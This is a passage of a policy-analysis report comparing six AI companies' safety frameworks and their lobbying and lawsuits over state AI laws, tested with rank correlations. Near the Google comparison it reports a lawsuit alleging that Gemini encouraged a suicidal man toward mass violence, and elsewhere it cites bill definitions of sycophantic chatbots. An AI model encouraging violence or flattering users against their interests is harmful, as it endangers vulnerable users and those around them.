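In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He criticized xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reported that xAI had not yet shown it was likely to prove a violation of its free-speech rights.

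xAI appealed, and the case was still open in July. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by an advocacy group that supports the law, says Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply. They face the same duty as xAI and presumably have trade secrets of their own, so the cost of the law alone doesn't easily explain why xAI went to court. xAI had also refused to sign the copyright and transparency chapters of the EU's code, so its objection to disclosing training data is at least consistent.

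The second suit concerned Colorado's AI Act, a 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination. According to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026), the act would require employers and others who use AI for sensitive decisions to run risk management programs, assess their systems' effects, review them every year and make disclosures. The law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. xAI sued on 9 April (Simpson, *xAI v. Bonta*).

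The US Justice Department intervened on xAI's side on 24 April. This was its first intervention in a case against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). It argued that Colorado violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because the law required companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups, while exempting some kinds of discrimination meant to increase diversity.

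The suit may have worked without a ruling on that argument. AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026), which is not a very strong source, says a federal court paused enforcement. It also describes a replacement bill that would remove the law's mandatory bias audits and disclosures and delay its start until January 2027.

xAI has less obvious commercial reason to fight this law than a company that sells hiring software does. Grok is mostly a consumer chatbot. Musk's well-known hostility to diversity policies may explain the suit better than the cost of compliance would, although xAI also sells its models to developers who could use them for decisions that the law covers.

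In early 2026, xAI also faced a controversy over sexual images that people made with Grok. Neither suit challenges a rule on such images. Level 4 therefore describes only xAI's actions on training data and discrimination, and is not evidence that the company fought laws on sexual deepfakes equally hard.

In August 2024, OpenAI supported AB 3211, a California bill requiring labels on AI-generated content, including deepfakes, according to Reuters' *OpenAI supports California AI bill requiring 'watermarking' of synthetic content* (2024). The same month, it opposed SB 1047 and suggested that states work on deepfakes instead. Its support for AB 3211 was consistent with that suggestion, though labeling is a fairly mild requirement.

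### Meta, Anthropic and Microsoft

Meta's public objections in 2026 concerned social media more than chatbots. A law Newsom signed alongside SB 1119 bars companies from offering "addictive" feeds to anyone under 16. Meta said this would make it harder to show teenagers content they enjoy, and argued that personalization also helps it choose material suitable for their age, according to the Associated Press's *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026). Weeks earlier, Meta had agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle a suit in which California and 28 other states accused it of deliberately designing features to addict children. Its advertising business gave it a financial interest in the new law.

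Meta has mostly defended its own conduct on chatbots. After Reuters reported on an internal document about what Meta's chatbots could say, a spokesperson said the company's policies prohibit content that sexualizes children, according to Semafor's *Uncommon bonds*. The spokesperson was responding to an accusation, and the statement includes no position on any bill.

Anthropic's record is less clear. TechNet's opposition to SB 243 and AB 1064 counts slightly against Anthropic. Semafor described Anthropic as standing out among AI companies for pushing for basic guardrails, but that isn't the same as supporting a particular chatbot rule. In September 2026, Anthropic supported California laws that create a registry of independent AI auditors and set rules for organizations that evaluate AI models, the Associated Press reported. These laws could help enforce rules on present harms, but they are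 closer to the catastrophic-risk laws that Anthropic already supported.

| Company | In its own name | Through trade groups |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No firm placement | 3 on AB 1064 and SB 243 |
| OpenAI | 3 on AB 1064; 2 on the ballot measures; 0 on SB 1119 | 3 on AB 1064 and SB 243 |
| Google | 2 on the 2026 state chatbot bills | 3 on AB 1064; mixed on SB 243 |
| Meta | 3 on the law against addictive feeds | 3 on AB 1064; mixed on SB 243 |
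| xAI | 4 on AB 2013 and Colorado's AI Act | No firm placement |
| Microsoft | No firm placement | No firm placement |

Even if Anthropic had clearly stayed silent on these chatbot rules, its silence would be weak evidence of restraint. So few teenagers use Claude that most of the rules would have little effect on the company, and endorsing them would require little sacrifice too.

Microsoft doesn't appear in Lima-Strong's two reports on the California bills or in Transformer's coverage of the six state bills. It may still have been involved, because its lobbyists or trade groups could have acted without attracting attention. Its position on Colorado's law would be the most useful to know, because that law affects employers and Microsoft owns LinkedIn.

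### The companies' reasons and the replies

One common objection is that states will pass conflicting rules. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warned that a patchwork of laws would make compliance harder without protecting children well. The worry is reasonable, since a company might have to build a different product for each state.

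But the laws may vary less than one would expect from the number of bills. SB 243 resembles a law that New York passed earlier in 2025, and the six bills that Transformer examined mostly copied Oregon's. Some of the differences came from exemptions that favored the industry, and a company that helps narrow a bill in one state is partly responsible for the resulting variation.

Companies and their allies also object that the duties are vague. A CCIA policy manager said AB 1064 could lead to a wave of lawsuits because it used "subjective" standards, such as its restriction on chatbots that put validating a user's beliefs ahead of accuracy. TechNet complained that SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot still covered general-purpose models, according to Daily Journal's *Tech groups ask Newsom to veto child chatbot restriction bills*.

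Legislators can partly answer this objection with better drafting. SB 1119, for example, defines "excessively sycophantic" behavior as flattery that is likely to substantially impair a user's autonomy or choices. This is more precise, though a court would still have to interpret it. The companies' own frameworks are also vague, but companies seem much more comfortable with vague standards that they interpret themselves.

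Free speech is the objection most likely to defeat a law outright. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) noted that many state laws on children's online safety have faced First Amendment challenges. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* responds to this objection by arguing that chatbots are products, and that a company should be liable for a harmful one just as a carmaker is for a faulty airbag.

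This analogy works better for some duties than for others. A time limit or a parental control resembles a safety feature, while a rule about what a chatbot may say to a teenager looks more like a speech restriction. SB 1119 contains both kinds of duty, so a court could uphold one part and strike down another.

Companies also warn that restrictions would take useful tools away from children. The head of the Chamber of Progress argued that almost any AI tool, including educational ones, would fit AB 1064's definition of a companion. OpenAI says that in a given week, nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. That figure is plausible, though OpenAI has good reason to emphasize it, and a complete ban would take a useful tool from teenagers who use ChatGPT for homework.

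The number is much less informative about rules that restrict particular features. A chatbot can still explain algebra if rules bar it from claiming to be conscious or discouraging a child from talking to an adult. SB 1119 took roughly this approach, and OpenAI's support for it suggests that companies can accept fairly detailed child-safety duties if they can keep their users.

Whether to let private parties sue to enforce these laws is a harder question. The American Innovators Network warned that SB 243 would invite speculative suits that small companies couldn't afford. That may be true of startups, but it is a weak argument for shielding the six companies in this report from private suits. The usual alternative is to let only the attorney general sue. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI regulation, told Transformer that many attorneys general may not have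 the staff or money to enforce these laws.

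## Testing the three explanations against all six companies

The table below ranks the six companies on the three outcomes and on the indicators for each explanation. On the outcomes, 1 means earliest, strictest or least opposed to present-harm rules. If an explanation is right, companies with low numbers on its indicators should also have low numbers on the outcomes it predicts. For example, the companies with the strongest evidence of belief get the lowest numbers because mission belief predicts that they will publish first. Tied companies share the average of their places, so three companies tied for first each get a 2.

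| Company | Date | Strictness (SaferAI) | Opposition | Belief | Market standing, 2023 | Business customers | Early privacy cases | No FTC order, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Meta | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Microsoft | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
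| xAI | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |

Competitive position and regulatory exposure each have two indicators. For the frameworks' dates and strictness, the indicators are market standing for competitive position and early privacy cases for regulatory exposure. For rules on present harms, they are dependence on consumers for competitive position and the FTC's orders for regulatory exposure.

Some of these ranks are judgment calls. Microsoft and xAI published in the same month, and the table puts Microsoft first. The opposition column uses the highest level of opposition a company reached on any rule, directly or through a trade group, and counts a company with no firm placement as silent. Anthropic ties with OpenAI in that column only because Anthropic belongs to TechNet.

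### Which predictions held

| Explanation | Who publishes first | Whose text is strict | Who fights present-harm rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission belief | Met | Undecided | Met |
| Competitive position, if leaders can afford restraint | Failed | Failed | Met |
| Competitive position, if challengers use safety to stand out | Met | Undecided | Met |
| Regulatory exposure | Failed | Undecided | Undecided |

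Mission belief correctly predicts the first three companies to adopt frameworks. It fails if a founder's belief is supposed to be enough for early adoption, because xAI adopted last despite its founder's belief. It also predicts that belief makes no difference to present-harm rules, but that prediction is easy to meet with so few companies.

Strictness is harder to judge. Anthropic and OpenAI have the strictest texts, but Google DeepMind is roughly level with Meta. The believers were also expected to loosen their frameworks last. They loosened them first, but they had also published first. Google DeepMind added its competitor clause about nine months after publishing, Anthropic broadened its own after 13 months and OpenAI added one after 16, while xAI weakened its draft after six. Meta complicates the comparison because one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought it had backslid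 on pausing even as it added loss of control to its framework.

The leader version of the competitive-position explanation fails because Anthropic published its framework before OpenAI did, then loosened it as its position improved. The challenger version fits both facts, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI, which led in 2023 and depended heavily on consumers, wrote a framework that scored within a point of Anthropic's.

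Regulatory exposure predicts the wrong order of publication, since the companies with the longest legal histories were not the first to publish. It does better on present harms, and a third lawsuit by xAI supports it here. On 27 July 2026, the company sued Minnesota over the first state ban on "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of real people. *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI ‘nudification’ tech* (Levy and Ortutay, 2026) reported that the law carries a penalty of $500,000 per violation. The law applies to the company that supplies the tool, whereas most deepfake laws punish the people who make the images.

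xAI said it didn't dispute the state's interest in stopping people from distributing such images without consent. It objected that the law also covers images whose subjects had consented, and that it has no exemption for companies that try in good faith to prevent abuse. A federal appeals court sided with xAI and put the ban on hold, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*.

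This law affected xAI especially directly, because sexualized images made with Grok had caused a worldwide backlash that January. Its other two suits fit the explanation less well. OpenAI and Anthropic face the same duty to disclose training data and chose to comply. In Colorado, xAI complained of a severe burden, but it also argued that the law would make developers "embed the state's preferred views" in their systems, according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026). That objection is at least as political as financial. OpenAI's support for SB 1119 also counts against the explanation, because an exposed company backed a costly rule.

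### One correlation in full

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 when they match perfectly, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. The clearest match in the table is between dates and strictness.

| Company | Date rank | Strictness rank | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
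| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| Meta | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Microsoft | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2. The formula for n companies is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1)). For these six companies, it gives 1 − 12/210, or 0.94.

Six companies can be ranked by strictness in 720 different orders. One of these matches the date order exactly, and five more differ from it only by swapping two adjacent companies. If the strictness order were random, the probability of agreement at least this close would be 6 in 720, or about 0.8 percent.

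Early publishers also wrote stricter texts, but this doesn't test any of the three explanations because it compares one outcome with another. The pattern could hold whether the companies acted from belief, for commercial advantage or out of fear of regulation.

### Nine tests on six companies

The next table shows the Spearman correlation between each explanation's indicator and each outcome, adjusted for tied ranks.

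| Explanation | Date | Strictness | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission belief | 0.70 | 0.46 | −0.18 |
| Competitive position | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Regulatory exposure | −0.56 | −0.56 | 0.61 |

Nine tests have a decent chance of producing one good result by luck. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the normal 5 percent standard by the number of tests. The stricter standard is about 0.56 percent, or four of the 720 possible orders of six companies. A perfect match without ties would meet it, since only one order is perfect. A match with two neighboring companies swapped would not, because six orders do at least that well. None of the nine correlations meets the stricter standard.

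Competitive position scores highest in every column, but most of its advantage on dates comes from how it ranks the companies at the bottom. Mission belief puts xAI fourth and Meta last, but the actual order was the reverse. Competitive position puts xAI last because xAI had no model in September 2023, and a company with nothing to release has little reason to write a release policy. It is reasonable to count the three frameworks from February 2025 as a tie, since they all responded to the same deadline. Mission belief then scores 0.87 on dates and competitive position 0.83.

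The high correlation also hides the failure of the leader version's main prediction, which was that OpenAI would publish first. The correlation is based on that version's indicator.

### Four pairs of companies

The political scientist Arend Lijphart called this problem "many variables, small N", where N is the number of cases. According to adambrown.info's *Comparative politics and the comparative method*, he eventually settled on two remedies, finding more cases or choosing a few that are similar enough to reduce the number of variables. Few other frontier developers exist, so comparing pairs of similar companies is the better option.

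**xAI and Meta** differ in what their leaders have said about catastrophe. Elon Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, told US senators in September 2023 that there was some chance it would kill everyone, and warned jurors in 2026 that it "could kill us all". Mark Zuckerberg described deception by AI models as one of the "longer-term theoretical risks" and said Meta focused more on risks it could already see. The Future of Life Institute collected these statements.

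If a leader's warnings produced a strong framework, xAI's should be much stricter than Meta's, but SaferAI scored Meta five points higher. xAI ranked ahead of Meta in the institute's previous overall ranking, as Fortune (2025) reported, but nothing suggests that Musk's warnings gave xAI a clearly better framework than a company whose leaders mostly played the danger down. One could reply that xAI was young and short of staff, but Anthropic was also fairly young when it published its framework in 2023.

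Leaders' views may have had more influence on which dangers the frameworks cover. Zuckerberg said that worrying about bioweapons "makes a lot of sense", and Meta's first framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Musk often talks about AI taking charge, and xAI's framework covers loss of control.

**Anthropic and OpenAI** have similar founding missions and nearly equal framework scores, but their politics have differed. OpenAI itself opposed both SB 1047 and AB 1064, while Anthropic gave qualified support to SB 1047 and took no known position of its own on AB 1064. They also split over preemption. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reports that OpenAI joined Meta and Google in pressing the White House and Congress to stop states from regulating AI. Those three companies' chatbots had the most teenage users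 in Pew's survey, and Anthropic's had the fewest.

The number of teenagers who use ChatGPT easily explains the difference over chatbots, but not the difference over SB 1047, a bill on mass casualties that had nothing to do with teenage users. OpenAI's beliefs may have changed. In 2023, Altman urged senators to require federal licenses and outside audits for AI developers. Two years later he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. Evidence of what OpenAI's leaders believed before September 2023 may therefore be a poor guide to what they thought by the time they opposed the bill.

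**Microsoft and Meta** published their frameworks within days of each other, and both had paid to settle federal privacy cases. They differ in how much they depend on consumers. According to AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026), Meta had put $65 million into its two election committees by February 2026, more than three times what Anthropic donated to the other side. Quartz reported that Brian Rice, Meta's vice president of public policy, blamed a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations". Microsoft has no clearly documented position on any of the present-harm rules compared here.

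Dependence on consumers had no visible effect on when Meta and Microsoft published their frameworks, but it may have had a large effect on how they treated state laws. Chatbots alone don't explain why the two companies treated those laws differently, because Meta AI had only somewhat more teenage users than Copilot. Meta has much more at stake in Instagram and its advertising business.

**Google DeepMind and Google** share owners, customers and legal risks, so these can't easily explain a difference between the laboratory and its parent. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said the world must take AI's risks as seriously as climate change. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said at the Paris summit that the biggest risk "could be missing out".

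Google's laboratory published a framework before the Seoul pledge, while Google itself worked on state chatbot bills that would exempt some of its own products. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that by September 2026, several states had enacted chatbot laws that were written with heavy industry input and exempt most popular chatbots. Google had a growing legal interest in the subject. In March, the family of a 36-year-old man who died by suicide had sued the company, alleging that Gemini encouraged him to commit acts of mass violence. Google responded that AI models "are not perfect" and that Gemini had referred the man to a crisis hotline.

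The simplest explanation is that researchers worried about catastrophe wrote the framework, while policy staff worked to protect the products. But when these concerns conflicted, the parent company's seem to have prevailed, since Google opposed SB 1047, a bill that addressed the same dangers as the framework its laboratory had just written.

### What changes under other choices

Small changes to the data or the coding can move these correlations a good deal.

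| Version | Date and strictness | Belief and date | Belief and strictness | Market standing and date | Market standing and strictness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Without Anthropic | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| xAI's final date | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| February 2025 as a three-way tie | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Future of Life Institute's grades, without Microsoft | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

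Dropping Anthropic changes the results more than dropping any other company. The case for mission belief becomes much weaker, especially as an explanation of strictness. Market standing then perfectly predicts the order in which the other five companies published their frameworks, so Anthropic is the only company whose publication date doesn't fit its market standing.

Using xAI's final date changes nothing, because xAI is last either way.

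Ranking strictness by the Future of Life Institute's grades instead of SaferAI's ratings raises its correlation with belief from 0.46 to 0.78. Nearly all of the increase comes from Google DeepMind and Meta trading places, since leaving out Microsoft but keeping SaferAI's order gives 0.45. The order of the dates matches the institute's grades perfectly, but five companies can be ordered in only 120 ways, so the probability of a perfect match by chance is 1 in 120. That is the same probability as for the single swap among six companies, and it also fails the corrected standard.

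Recoding trade-group positions as silence lowers Anthropic's opposition to level 1 and Google's to level 2. The correlation between dependence on consumers and opposition then rises from 0.64 to 0.95, and the one for FTC orders rises from 0.61 to 0.85. The correlation for mission belief changes from −0.18 to 0.19, which is still close to zero.

The recoded version seems more accurate, since a trade group's position is weak evidence of what any one member wants. Counting Meta's election spending as a campaign against state rules would raise Meta to level 4 but leave the correlation at 0.95.

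Even a score of 0.95, the highest possible given the ties, isn't significant after correction, because 12 of the 720 arrangements, or one in 60, produce it.

### Objections to the comparison

All six companies have frameworks, so this comparison breaks what MIT OpenCourseWare's slides on small-sample comparison call the "golden rule" against selecting cases by their outcome. It can show why some companies acted earlier or more strictly than others, but not why companies adopt frameworks at all.

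Two companies without frameworks, Mistral and Z.ai, provide a little more evidence. Mistral's chief executive has called warnings of extreme risk "distraction tactics", which fits the mission-belief explanation. But the chief executive of Z.ai, which made the Seoul pledge under the name Zhipu AI, signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until it is safe and has public support. As of June 2026, Z.ai still had no published framework. Its case, like xAI's, suggests that a leader's stated concern isn't enough to make a company adopt one.

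The companies also copy one another, so they aren't six independent cases. If Meta, Microsoft and xAI count as one case because they answered the same pledge in the same month, there are only four cases and 24 possible orders, and no result could meet the corrected standard. But imitation can't explain who went first, and it can't easily explain why the later companies copied so selectively.

Belief correlates with market standing at 0.71, and dependence on consumers correlates with FTC orders at 0.89. Statistics can't separate causes that almost always occur together in six companies. Looking at one rule at a time works better. For example, exposure explains xAI's suit over nudification but not its suit over training data.

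Some companies may be more careful than others in everything they do, for reasons such as who manages them, and this could also explain all three outcomes. The Future of Life Institute's grades on current harms, which cover matters such as safety benchmarks and serious incidents, run from B- for Anthropic through C for OpenAI and Google DeepMind to D- for Meta and F for xAI, nearly the same order as its framework grades. The same panel gave both sets of grades, though, so a reviewer's general opinion of a company may have influenced both.

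**Indicators chosen after the fact.** This objection is hard to answer because anyone choosing an indicator now already knows the dates. If business customers replace market standing as the measure of competitive position, the correlation between competitive position and dates falls from 0.90 to 0.28, and the correlation with strictness falls from 0.81 to 0.15. Limiting the evidence on belief and market standing to the period before September 2023 prevents the worst circularity, but it still leaves several plausible indicators to choose from. A stronger test would fix the indicators now and apply them to future laws and revisions.

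A single company can drive the result, and the mission belief explanation depends most on Anthropic. The best way to address this is to study Anthropic over time as well as comparing it with the other companies. Slides published by NCRM, a British center for research methods, recommend this combination because causal processes are easiest to see within a single case. Anthropic's history provides mixed evidence. The company published its framework before any government asked, which supports mission belief, but it dropped its pause commitment as competition grew, which supports competitive position.
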